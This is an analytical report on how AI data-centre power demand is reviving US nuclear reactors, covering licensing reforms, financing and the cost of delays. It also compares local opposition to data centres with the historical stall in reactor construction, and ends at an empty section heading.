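US electricity use had barely grown since 2007, so few utilities needed new power plants. Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, changed that. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that they had used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. That range is wide enough that a utility building for data centres could build too much, as utilities did in the 1970s.

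Technology companies take on part of that risk when they sign a power purchase agreement, a promise to buy a plant's electricity at agreed prices, often for 20 years. The plant's owner can then show lenders a customer that can pay, instead of a forecast of household demand. Reactors suit these customers because data centres run day and night and several of the companies have promised to cut their carbon emissions.

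However, the customer usually pays only for electricity it receives, so the plant's owner bears the cost if construction runs late. Long contracts have therefore helped existing plants more than new ones.

### Restarts and upgrades

Owners closed Palisades in Michigan, Three Mile Island 1 in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa between 2019 and 2022, largely for financial reasons. All three now have restart projects. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of Three Mile Island 1, the undamaged neighbour of the reactor that melted in 1979, for 20 years. Its owner, Constellation, expected to spend $1.6 billion on the restart. Google signed a 25-year contract for power from Duane Arnold in 2025, and the Department of Energy completed a loan of up to $1.9 billion for that plant in September 2026 (Proctor, 2026, *DOE Closes $1.9-Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant*).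 Palisades also has a federal loan, but its main customers are rural electricity cooperatives, so data centres do not explain every restart.

Canary Media notes that no plant had ever restarted after a permanent shutdown when these projects began. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, treats the three restarts as evidence of how quickly regulators can act. They are weaker evidence about new reactors, because a restart avoids most of the construction work that made Vogtle expensive. The country also has few closed plants that are still intact.

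Owners can also get more power from running reactors by improving equipment such as turbines, a change the industry calls an uprate. In October 2026 Google signed a 20-year contract to support 890 megawatts of uprates at 11 Constellation reactors (Patel (2026), in *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*). The Department of Energy then offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion for 1,100 megawatts of uprates at eight plants, according to Patel (2026), in *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*. The two totals probably overlap, but the uprates would still add about as much capacity as one new AP1000 reactor.

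### Faster licensing and narrower lawsuits

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power, and it reduced fees for companies developing new types of reactor. It also set a 25-month limit for reviewing some combined licence applications that use an approved design at an existing nuclear site.

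President Donald Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one could keep running. The order also gave the agency nine months to propose a complete revision of its rules and until November 2026 to finish it. A separate order that day set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030.

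The first reviews under this pressure were quick. TerraPower, a reactor company founded by Bill Gates, got a construction permit for its reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, 24 months after applying. The NRC finished the safety review 11% under budget, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower's Natrium Advanced Reactor*. The TVA got its permit for Clinch River, Tennessee, in 16 months, and the chemical company Dow got one in 20 months for Long Mott, a nuclear plant beside its factory in Texas.

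These permit times average 20 months. The AEC was about as quick in 1974, but utilities still cancelled or deferred about half of their reactors that year, so quick permits have not always been enough to get reactors built.

Two Supreme Court rulings in 2025 made it harder to challenge a project in court. One of them, *Seven County*, concerned a railway that would carry oil out of a basin in Utah. The federal appeals court in Washington, which had decided *Calvert Cliffs* in 1971, cancelled the railway's approval because regulators had not adequately studied the drilling and refining it would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. It held that judges must give agencies wide discretion over what to study, that an agency need not assess separate projects, and that a flaw in a review does not automatically cancel an approval.

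Three weeks later, in *NRC v. Texas*, the Court ruled 6–3 that only a party to an NRC licensing case can sue over the resulting licence. Texas and a local landowner had challenged a licence for a planned storage site for used reactor fuel. Texas had sent comments but never asked to intervene, and the NRC had refused to admit the landowner. Anyone the NRC refuses to admit can still ask a court to review that refusal. Under this rule, the City of Gary could have contested its exclusion from the Bailly proceeding in 1980, but not the licensing decision itself.

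Both rulings would have mattered more in the 1970s. Lawsuits did not cause Vogtle's overruns or end the V.C. Summer project.

### The NRC's new rules

An NRC rule of 30 October 2026 sets schedules for contested hearings. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the agency aims to finish the simplest cases in about six months and most others in about a year. Hearings will start as soon as possible after the agency admits an objection, rather than after its staff complete their technical review.

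One of the Bailly proceedings had still not reached a hearing after 20 months, so the new schedule could have saved that project a good deal of time. But intervenors will have to start their case before they can read the staff's full safety findings. The rule was due to take effect in early December and covers only hearing opportunities that open after it does.

Another 2026 rule lets a company cite earlier federal work in its licence application if the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) has authorised the reactor and tested it successfully. Executive Order 14300 called for the NRC to examine only the new risks of commercial use. The final rule is somewhat stricter, because the applicant must show how the earlier authorisation meets the NRC's own requirements and account for any change in design, site or safety assumptions.

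In November the NRC also moved to narrow the work of its independent experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. They will concentrate on new technologies and important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The change takes effect 75 days after publication, in 2027 at the earliest, unless the agency receives significant objections. The committee's chairman supports the change.

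These changes are small parts of a larger revision. In July the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes it as possibly the most consequential in a generation.

| Earlier obstacle | What has changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Licence reviews lasting years | Deadline of 18 months | A separate operating licence for each of the newly approved projects |
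| Long contested hearings | Target dates and an earlier start | Intervenors can still raise safety objections |
| Court orders over environmental reviews | More deference to agencies | Agencies must still carry out the reviews |
| Nearly 200 licence amendments at Vogtle | An updated AP1000 certification | Approval of each site, and of any new changes |
| Local refusal to plan for accidents | Smaller emergency zones for some small reactors | A ten-mile zone for large reactors |
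| Overruns that owners could not recover | Federal loans for part of the cost | Somebody still has to pay for overruns |

Dow's partner, the reactor company X-energy, expects its design to need an emergency zone of 400 metres, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). With a zone that small, a county would have much less power to block a finished reactor by refusing to plan an evacuation, as Suffolk County did at Shoreham.

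The updated AP1000 certification runs until 2066, and future applicants will not need separate approval for changes the NRC has already evaluated at Vogtle, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026).

All three projects approved in 2026 use the old two-step licence, which, as NEI Magazine explains, lets companies finish the design while they build. The projects should therefore avoid many of the amendments that Vogtle needed, but they again face the risk of expensive late changes, which the NRC designed the combined licence to reduce.

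### Safety and the NRC's independence

In December 2025, Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, accused the NRC of rushing its review of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor. The reactor uses liquid sodium, which can catch fire, as its coolant, and it has no conventional containment building. TerraPower replies that sodium works at close to normal air pressure, so a leak would not release a burst of steam, and that several other barriers would hold back radioactive material. The dispute matters more under two-step licensing because the NRC will settle some of the remaining questions after much of the plant is built.

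The NRC finished its Clinch River review four months early, but that does not necessarily mean the review was careless. The agency had approved the site for small reactors years before, and the design, GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300, is based on a larger reactor that the agency had already studied (World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026)).

The NRC reasonably maintains that its hearing rule leaves safety standards unchanged, but the wider programme could change them. Executive Order 14300 also told the agency to reconsider its radiation limits, which assume that even very small doses do some harm. The order's supporters think this assumption makes plants more expensive without making anyone safer, while critics consider the assumption a sensible precaution when the evidence is uncertain.

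The objection about independence seems stronger. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their important rules to the White House for review. That June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, without giving a public reason. The government also has a financial interest in the result, because under a partnership with Westinghouse's owners announced in October 2025, it can receive a share of the company's profits if the deal goes ahead. The AEC had a similar conflict of interest before Congress split it up.

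Supporters of the changes reply that elected leaders should decide how to balance reactor risks against the need for electricity, and that the old NRC considered the dangers of approving a reactor but not those of refusing one. Ho Nieh, the agency's chairman, says it can review safety rigorously and still keep to a schedule. The evidence for this so far is that permits have been issued on time, but a review can finish on time and still miss something.

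### What is being built in December 2026

| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Under construction | Kemmerer 1, Wyoming (345 MW) |
| Construction permit, but no final decision to build | Clinch River, Tennessee (300 MW); Long Mott, Texas (four reactors of 80 MW) |
| Combined licence, but not started | Fermi 3, Michigan; Lee 1 and 2, South Carolina; North Anna 3, Virginia; Turkey Point 6 and 7, Florida |
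| Partly built and abandoned, with a decision planned for 2028 | V.C. Summer 2 and 3, South Carolina |
| Announced or in early development | Up to six AP1000s in Kentucky; small reactors at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, and near Richland, Washington; eight large reactors in an agreement with South Korea |

The table covers commercial reactors. Kairos Power is also building Hermes, a small test reactor, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In *From theory to reality*, Piercy describes seeing dozens of foundation piles there.

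TerraPower started building the reactor at Kemmerer in April 2026, after almost two years of site preparation. In September its main contractor, Bechtel, which had managed daily construction at Vogtle, left the project. The two companies could not agree on terms for the next phase, according to *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* (Meadows, 2026). Bechtel had been choosing between about seven proposals for housing the workers, so those plans stalled. TerraPower had not named a replacement by mid-October, but it says that work is continuing and that the plant will still open in 2031 (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project*). The NRC had issued the permit six months before Bechtel left, so licensing did not cause the split.

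The owners of the other two approved projects are waiting. The TVA has not announced a construction date for Clinch River. Dow's board has not decided whether to build Long Mott and expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. Dow wants to finish more of the design and secure equipment before it commits most of the money, something V.C. Summer's owners failed to do.

In October 2025 Santee Cooper chose the investment firm Brookfield to complete the two unfinished reactors at V.C. Summer. Brookfield would pay Santee Cooper $2.7 billion if the project goes ahead, and Santee Cooper aims to own 25% of the finished plant, according to World Nuclear News' *MoU marks next step in potential VC Summer sale*. Brookfield plans to make its final decision in the first quarter of 2028, and Santee Cooper makes clear that Brookfield is not committed to funding construction until then. By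 that time the reactors will have stood unfinished for more than ten years.

Companies have announced much more reactor capacity than they are building. In January 2026 Meta agreed to a deal for up to eight TerraPower reactors, the first two by 2032. In October a developer proposed the Kentucky site, which could hold 6,600 megawatts of AP1000s (Patel (2026), in *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky*). Holtec, the company restarting Palisades, hopes to open small reactors in 2036 at Oyster Creek, the site of the first plant GE sold at a fixed price, in 1963 (Patel (2026), in *Holtec Targets 2036 for 1.36-GW SMR-300 Project at Oyster Creek*).

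The Washington project belongs to Energy Northwest, formerly the Washington Public Power Supply System, which defaulted on its bonds in the 1980s. The project is now in engineering design, with Fluor as a contractor (World Nuclear News' *X-energy selects Fluor for second Xe-100 project* (2026)).

None of these announcements is a firm order for a large reactor. Even a licence application is a poor guide to whether a reactor will be built, since companies finished only two of the 28 they applied to build between 2007 and 2009.

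### Public money for large reactors

In June 2026 the Department of Energy conditionally committed $17.5 billion in loans to buy parts for up to ten AP1000 reactors. The parts would include reactor vessels and steam turbines, which few factories can make and which buyers must order years ahead. Westinghouse says that buying them early could shorten a project by up to three years.

The department would make up to five loans, each for a site with two reactors. Before a project could borrow, Westinghouse and a local power company would each have to commit $500 million of their own money. Westinghouse has letters of intent from seven possible partners, according to World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026). The letters do not oblige anyone to build, and the department will not release money until the companies meet further technical, legal, environmental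 and financial conditions.

The agreement with South Korea followed on 1 October. World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) describes a $120 billion framework for six AP1000s and two Korean APR1400s. It names no sites, but Cameco, which owns 49% of Westinghouse, says the reactors will be built on federal land, starting with two AP1000s. The two governments agreed to cooperate on transferring a first $10 billion by the end of 2026, mainly for parts.

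The loans and the framework both serve the president's target of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Some reactors might use both, so the two should not simply be added together.

The framework sets aside $100 billion for construction and $20 billion as a reserve, enough to cover a 20% overrun. Vogtle cost more than twice its first estimate. If the eight reactors had half Vogtle's percentage overrun, they would cost about $57 billion extra, nearly three times the reserve. The parts loans give partial protection because Westinghouse would supply those items at a fixed price. But that price does not cover on-site construction, where much of the trouble at Vogtle and V.C. Summer arose.

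### Who would pay for overruns

A long contract can pay for a restart much more easily than for a new reactor. Let K be the construction cost per kilowatt, r the yearly return that investors require, n the length of the contract in years and h the number of hours a year the plant runs. To recover the cost within the contract, the owner must charge

Capital cost per kilowatt-hour = K × r / [h × (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))]

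With an 8% return, a 20-year contract and 8,000 hours of operation a year, each $1,000 of cost per kilowatt of capacity adds about 1.3 cents to the price of a kilowatt-hour. The table applies this to four projects, including a South Carolina gas plant for Dominion and Santee Cooper, the companies left with the V.C. Summer losses. The plant's cost comes from *Dominion Energy, Santee Cooper receive state approval for $5B gas project* (Howland, 2026), and its size from Industrial Info Resources' *South Carolina Regulators Give Green Light to 2,180-MW Gas-Fired Power Plant*. The Clinch River estimate comes from ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight*.

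| Project | Estimated cost | Capacity (MW) | Cost per kW | Capital cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island 1 restart | $1.6 billion | 835 | $1,900 | 2.4 cents |
| Gas plant in South Carolina | $5 billion | 2,180 | $2,300 | 2.9 cents |
| Eight reactors in the Korean framework | $100 billion | about 9,400 | $10,600 | 13.5 cents |
| First reactor at Clinch River | $5.4 billion | 300 | $18,000 | 22.9 cents |

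These comparisons are rough. The gas plant will need a lot of fuel, and reactors can earn federal tax credits and run for 60 years or more, so an owner might accept slower repayment. But the two estimates for new reactors leave out interest during construction. At 8% over six years, interest would add about $1.5 billion at Clinch River.

Other customers can end up paying for data centres in several ways. If a technology company buys the output of a reactor that is already running, everyone else has to find power elsewhere. Restarts and uprates avoid this by adding supply, but may not do so fast enough. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to pay power plants in advance to be available. Its independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of one year's $14.7 billion auction cost to data centres.

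If a utility builds a plant for a data centre that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for the surplus capacity, much as Kansas customers did for part of Wolf Creek. Some state commissions now reduce this risk by making large new users pay for most of the capacity they reserve, whether they use it or not. But if those payments are fixed in advance, they do not cover the extra cost of a reactor that ends up twice as expensive as planned. South Carolina regulators declined the Sierra Club's request to cap the cost of the gas plant when they approved it in June 2026.

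In principle, Brookfield's plan for V.C. Summer avoids the problem because it needs no money from electricity customers, according to Nuclear News' *Santee Cooper opts to reboot Summer reactor project* (2025). Private investors would carry the construction risk, which may be one reason they want until 2028 to decide.

The TVA has no shareholders to absorb a loss. Its interim chief executive, Mike Skaggs, says that the people of the region should not have to pay the extra costs of a new technology that benefits the whole country. The Department of Energy has awarded the Clinch River project $400 million, about 7% of the estimated cost of the first reactor. When the permit arrived in September 2026, the TVA was still negotiating with its industry partners over who would pay the rest.

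## Whether delay and rising costs could slow AI data centres as they slowed reactors

AI data centres have revived interest in nuclear reactors, but more Americans now oppose having a data centre in their area than a nuclear plant. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71% opposed building an AI data centre locally and 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has not passed 63% since Gallup first asked about it in 2001. The series began too late to cover the weeks after Chernobyl in 1986, when another poll found that 78% opposed new reactors.

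### Opposition in 2025 and 2026

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), a report from a firm that sells research on local opposition, counts at least 75 projects that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. These projects were worth about $130 billion, roughly the same as those blocked or delayed in all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833.

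These totals probably overstate the effect, because they combine delays with cancellations. Developers also often apply in several regions at once and build only on the best site, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). A project that one town blocks may therefore open in another.

In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause on permits for large data centres. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the governor's order stops discretionary state environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more until officials finish a study of the industry's effects. The governor expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. New York had not attracted the biggest data centres even before the pause. Maine's governor vetoed a similar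 measure because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

Texas matters more, because developers had long found it the easiest state to build in. On 21 September Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres while other agencies studied their use of power and water. Baddour reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (2026) that campaigners had found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. The agency suspended 17 construction approvals and shut down its automated filing system.

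Abbott lost his re-election on 3 November, and his office ended the Texas data centre pause ten days later, before the grid operator had published its findings. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Hinojosa wants another moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents. She takes office on 19 January 2027.

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November, and 40 went against the industry. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Piqua, Ohio, residents voted to remove the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a Meta data centre, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*.

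None of these measures covers the whole country. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt in March, as Daly reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would bar anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment, and one of those laws expressly ended the moratorium. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would create a declared pause with published conditions, unlike the halts in reactor orders and GM crop approvals.

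### What companies built anyway

US data-centre capacity grew by 6.4 gigawatts (GW) in 2024 and 8.5 GW in 2025, according to Goldman Sachs. In the first quarter of 2026, when opponents disrupted a record number of projects, companies added another 2.2 GW, a slightly faster pace than in 2025. In May the bank expected 11.5 GW more by the end of the year.

It is too early for these figures to show the effect of the latest opposition. A typical data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build once the developer has its permits, so most data centres that opened early in 2026 probably had permits by 2024. The number of US reactors also kept rising until 1990, 17 years after utilities placed the last orders they did not cancel. The effect of fewer data centre permits should be visible within about two years.

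Opposition does not yet seem to be the main cause of delay either. Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time, but it names shortages of parts and workers as the most common reasons. In 1970 the AEC gave much the same explanation for late reactors and expected the trouble to pass, but construction times grew longer.

### How data centres differ from reactors

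| Feature | US reactors in the 1970s | AI data centres in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal approval | Two licences for every reactor | No federal licence for each site, but state and local permits |
| Build time | 7.5 years in 1973, later about ten | 18 to 24 months after permits |
| Interest during construction, at 8% a year | 53% of the overnight cost over ten years | 8% over two years |
| Growth in demand | Fell from 7.1% to 2.6% a year | Power demand forecast to grow about 46% a year from 2025 to 2027 |
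| Regulator who decides what the owner recovers | State utility commission | None |
| Substitutes | Coal plants, later gas | Mainly other data centres |
| Freedom to move | Little, because a utility served a fixed region | Considerable before construction starts |

AI data centres don't all need a licence from the same agency, so opponents usually have to win one site at a time and find it harder to affect the whole industry. The *Calvert Cliffs* judgment of 1971 affected 83 reactors at once because they all needed the same agency's approval. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review found that even within Texas, no single state office decides whether a data centre goes ahead.

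Reactor orders could stop without causing an electricity shortage because a utility that gave up a reactor could build a coal plant instead. A company that gives up a data centre still needs computing power, so it has to look for another site.

A company facing long delays may look abroad. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that countries where data centres can open quickly offer much better returns than countries with long waits for permits and grid connections. The Sanders bill aims to prevent such moves by banning exports of computer chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

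Microsoft faces the ordinary business risk that customers will not pay enough to cover the cost of a data centre. It does not face the risk that made reactors unattractive to utilities, which was that a state commission would refuse to let them recover the cost from customers. Commissions can still affect data centres indirectly, through the prices and conditions they set for power.

### What a year's delay costs

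Suppose a company has finished a 1 GW reactor or data centre but has to wait a year for a permit or a power connection. The $100 billion framework for eight reactors agreed with South Korea in 2026 implies that a reactor costs about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that a data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to chips and other computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else. The next generation of Nvidia chips could raise the total to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

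At 8% interest, compounded continuously, a year's delay adds about 8.3% to the money already spent. For the reactor, that is about $0.9 billion, or $1.1 billion if the owner has already paid interest over six years of construction.

During a year's delay, the owner would also miss about $0.7 billion of sales, if the reactor would have run for 8,000 hours and sold power at the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes data centres pay. The owner would get most of those sales eventually, because a reactor that opens a year late can also close a year later. Interest already measures the cost of waiting for them, so adding the missed sales would count the same loss twice.

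Chips lose value even when nobody is using them, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. A chip that spends a year in a closed building will probably retire on much the same date as it would have otherwise, so its owner loses a year of earnings for good. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking equipment must earn about 24% of their price each year to repay investors with a return. The cost of the delay is then

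Loss = 0.083 × long-lived parts + 0.24 × idle computing hardware

For the data centre, this gives $1.2 billion for the buildings and electrical equipment and $7.2 billion for the hardware.

| One-year delay to a finished 1 GW plant | Reactor | Data centre, chips idle | Data centre, chips used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $10.6 billion | $44 billion | $44 billion |
| Sales missed that year | $0.7 billion | $8–11 billion | Few |
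| Interest on long-lived parts | $0.9 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Lost year of chip earnings | None | $7.2 billion | Little |
| **Loss, without counting missed sales twice** | **$0.9 billion** | **$8.4 billion** | **about $1.2 billion** |
| Loss as a share of construction cost | 8% | 19% | 3% |

The figures for the data centre's missed sales come from *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, in the newsletter occamedge, and are the least reliable in the table. The $7.2 billion figure has better support, since Foxconn, which builds servers, puts yearly depreciation at about six times a $1.3 billion power bill, or $7.8 billion. Both loss estimates assume that the plant would only just have repaid its investors, so a very profitable data centre would lose more.

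Leaving chips idle also costs more the faster they become outdated. Epoch AI calculates that a 1 GW data centre costs about $13 billion a year to own and run if its hardware lasts three years, but $7 billion if it lasts seven.

A delay to a data centre therefore costs its owner far more than a delay to a reactor if the chips sit idle. If the chips can go elsewhere, the delay costs a smaller share of the project's total cost than it would for a reactor. An owner who foresees the delay can send the chips to another site or postpone buying them. But the other site needs spare power, and The Information reports that electricity for the most ambitious data centres is arriving much more slowly than companies announced. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life. At the same rate, a one-gigawatt data centre would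 lose more than $5 billion, which is between the two results in the table.

A delay before construction costs much less than a later one, since the developer has not yet bought chips or put up buildings. The pauses in New York and Texas mainly cause delays of this kind. A company can lose customers because of them, but they are unlikely to ruin it the way Seabrook's long wait for a licence ruined the plant's main owner.

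### The case that data centres could stall

Data-centre opponents organised much earlier in the boom than opponents of nuclear power did. States voted on halting reactors only in 1976, after orders had collapsed, and every measure failed. Data-centre opponents are winning votes while companies are still choosing sites, when a project is cheapest to abandon. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

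The industry has also begun to depend more on outside money. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once spending exceeds that cash, the companies have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. US utilities also depended on outside investors, and many gave up reactors when raising money became expensive.

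Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and MIT Technology Review found that banks were becoming choosier about data centres, but a few bad months are not a lasting loss of finance. AI data centres could follow the reactor pattern if lenders kept demanding higher returns and companies lowered their forecasts of how much computing power they could sell. Utilities faced both problems in 1974. Lower forecasts alone may be enough, as they seem to have been for the TVA in 1982.

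Profit margins may be thin enough for this to happen. If the newsletter's estimate is right, a gigawatt of computing power brings in $8 billion to $11 billion a year in revenue after allowing for idle time. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of owning and running it at $8.5 billion. At the lower end of the newsletter's range, revenue would not quite cover costs, so a modest fall in the price of AI services could make many new sites unprofitable.

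Local opposition would matter more in such a market. A company with plenty of money can wait for a permit or start again elsewhere, but one that already has to cut spending will probably drop its most troubled sites first. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) suggests that new pauses could also threaten investment and share prices. Delays could then raise borrowing costs, and higher borrowing costs could make further delays more expensive, as happened with reactors.

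### The case that data centres will keep growing

Even severe restrictions in some states would leave room for growth. Goldman Sachs forecasts 36.3 GW of new capacity in 2027. Suppose the states likely to restrict data centres hold 45% of it and block everything, no project moves to another state, and half of the remaining capacity opens late. About 10 GW would still open that year, more than in 2025. That would be a large reduction from the forecast, which matters to anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly, but data centres would still be opening, whereas reactor orders stopped.

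Developers could also resolve many opponents' objections by spending money. Half of the opponents in Gallup's follow-up survey mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned economic harm such as higher bills. The remaining objections were fewer and mostly about AI itself. In the 1970s, some intervenors dropped their cases when utilities agreed to build cooling towers. A data-centre developer could similarly offer to use less water or pay for new power lines.

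Developers can afford to pay much more for energy if this saves time. CRA (2025), an economic consultancy, calculates that a large technology company would pay almost 25% more for energy to open a data centre a year sooner. The Carnegie Endowment thinks companies should be willing to pay at least double the US electricity price. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a 1 GW site spends about $0.6 billion a year on electricity, so doubling the price would raise its total yearly cost by only about 7%. By comparison, the cost of newly completed reactors more than doubled between 1972 and 1976.

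This also explains why companies will pay for their own power plants and sign contracts with reactor owners. One of the first Texas permits after the pause was for a 750-megawatt gas plant to supply a SpaceX data centre, according to Mesa.

Politicians also have reasons to allow projects. Maine's governor wanted to help a struggling town, and Abbott's pause lasted less than eight weeks. Texas's new governor has said in interviews since her election that she doesn't hate data centres and wants a partnership that benefits Texans. Her demands, such as union labour and protection from higher bills, would make data centres more expensive but might not stop them.

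Fast construction helps companies stay ahead of new laws. Bills that the Texas legislature passes in the spring of 2027 generally won't take effect until 1 September. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI aimed to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to a gigawatt in 12 months. A developer that matched this pace after getting a Texas permit in November 2026 could have most of its site built by September. Reactors, by contrast, took years to build, which gave regulators time to change the rules repeatedly.

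If companies stopped opening new data centres, existing ones would keep running, and their owners could replace old chips with better ones. Reactor owners also got more power from old plants, but the gains were much smaller than those from a new generation of chips. The Sanders bill would forbid chip upgrades, while the state pauses mainly target new projects. Without a national law against upgrades, total computing power could keep growing for years after the last new site opened.

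## How the two cases are used in the debate on slowing AI

A few researchers brought reactors and GM crops into the debate on slowing AI in 2022 and 2023, well before towns began voting on data centres. Hardly any politicians supported a pause then, and the researchers were looking for past technologies that societies had given up despite the expected profits. Other writers use the same cases as warnings.

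### Nuclear power as a "resisted temptation"

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, applies this idea to nuclear power. France embraced reactors, while the United States kept its old ones but made new ones too expensive. Germany closed its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and Italy has had none since 1990. Heninger concludes that politics can decide whether a country uses a technology, so technological development is not inevitable.

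The study also estimates what the United States gave up. It takes $150 per megawatt-hour as the cost of electricity from a new US reactor, with construction making up 80% of that. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the US cost, so at Korean prices the electricity would cost

(0.2 × $150) + (0.8 × $150 ÷ 4) = $60 per megawatt-hour

Heninger then assumes that, under better regulation, nuclear electricity would be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal power and cost about the same as gas power. If nuclear replaced coal for a fifth of the US electricity supply, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, Americans would save $16 billion a year, about 4% of what they spend on electricity. Cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year, or 2,000 if nuclear replaced gas instead.

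The higher figures hold only if reactors replace every coal plant still running, because coal supplied only about 20% of US electricity by 2022. The estimate also attributes the whole cost gap with South Korea to regulation. If better rules only halved construction costs, the same calculation would give $90, well above the study's range of $40 to $70 for gas.

A more basic problem is that US utilities do not fit the definition of a resisted temptation. Those that deferred 70 reactors in 1974 were short of customers and credit, and were not giving up a profit to protect other people. The country may have lost cleaner air, but utilities could not charge for that. The US case therefore shows that a technology can become unprofitable. Germany fits the definition better, because its government closed working reactors and accepted the cost.

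AI Impacts also concludes that small groups can block single projects and grow into national movements. Its earliest US example is a reactor at Bodega Bay, California, which local protesters stopped in the early 1960s. But utilities ordered nearly 200 reactors over the next decade, so stopping that one did little to slow the industry.

Heninger says he does not know why US safety rules became so strict. Regulators may have had poor incentives, or activists may have deliberately pushed for costly rules. The answer matters to anyone who wants to slow AI, because campaigners can copy an activist strategy but can't control a regulator's incentives.

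### Whether a long pause would be a disaster

Heninger has also used the reactor case to argue against the belief that stopping AI for decades would require a world police state or end in ruin. Someone who learned in 1978 that the United States would build no new reactors until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war or an economic collapse, but growth continued in other industries.

A further premise of the argument is that strict rules in a leading country can hold back an industry everywhere, because skilled people and investors cluster in a few places and do not easily move. Another is that advanced AI depends on a few companies and on chips that governments can track. Heninger concludes that ordinary institutions could plausibly hold AI back for about 50 years, but finds little historical evidence about a pause of 1,000 years.

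The thought experiment exaggerates how much stopped. US utilities opened about 50 reactors after 1978, all ordered earlier. A comparable AI pause would let developers finish every model they had already planned. The news would also have surprised a well-informed person less than Heninger suggests, because Montgomery and Quirk were already asking in January 1978 whether the reactor market had ended.

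The reactor case is also much better evidence about halting construction than about halting research. Engineers went on to develop the French N4, the EPR and the AP1000, so Heninger's point that countries still build designs from before 1970 is true only of the basic reactor types. US companies mainly lost the experience gained by building the same plant repeatedly.

In AI, research and production are harder to separate, because a company that trains a large model learns how to train the next one. A halt to large training runs would interrupt research more directly than the end of reactor orders did, but researchers could still improve existing models and test ideas on smaller ones.

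### Whether AI has a substitute

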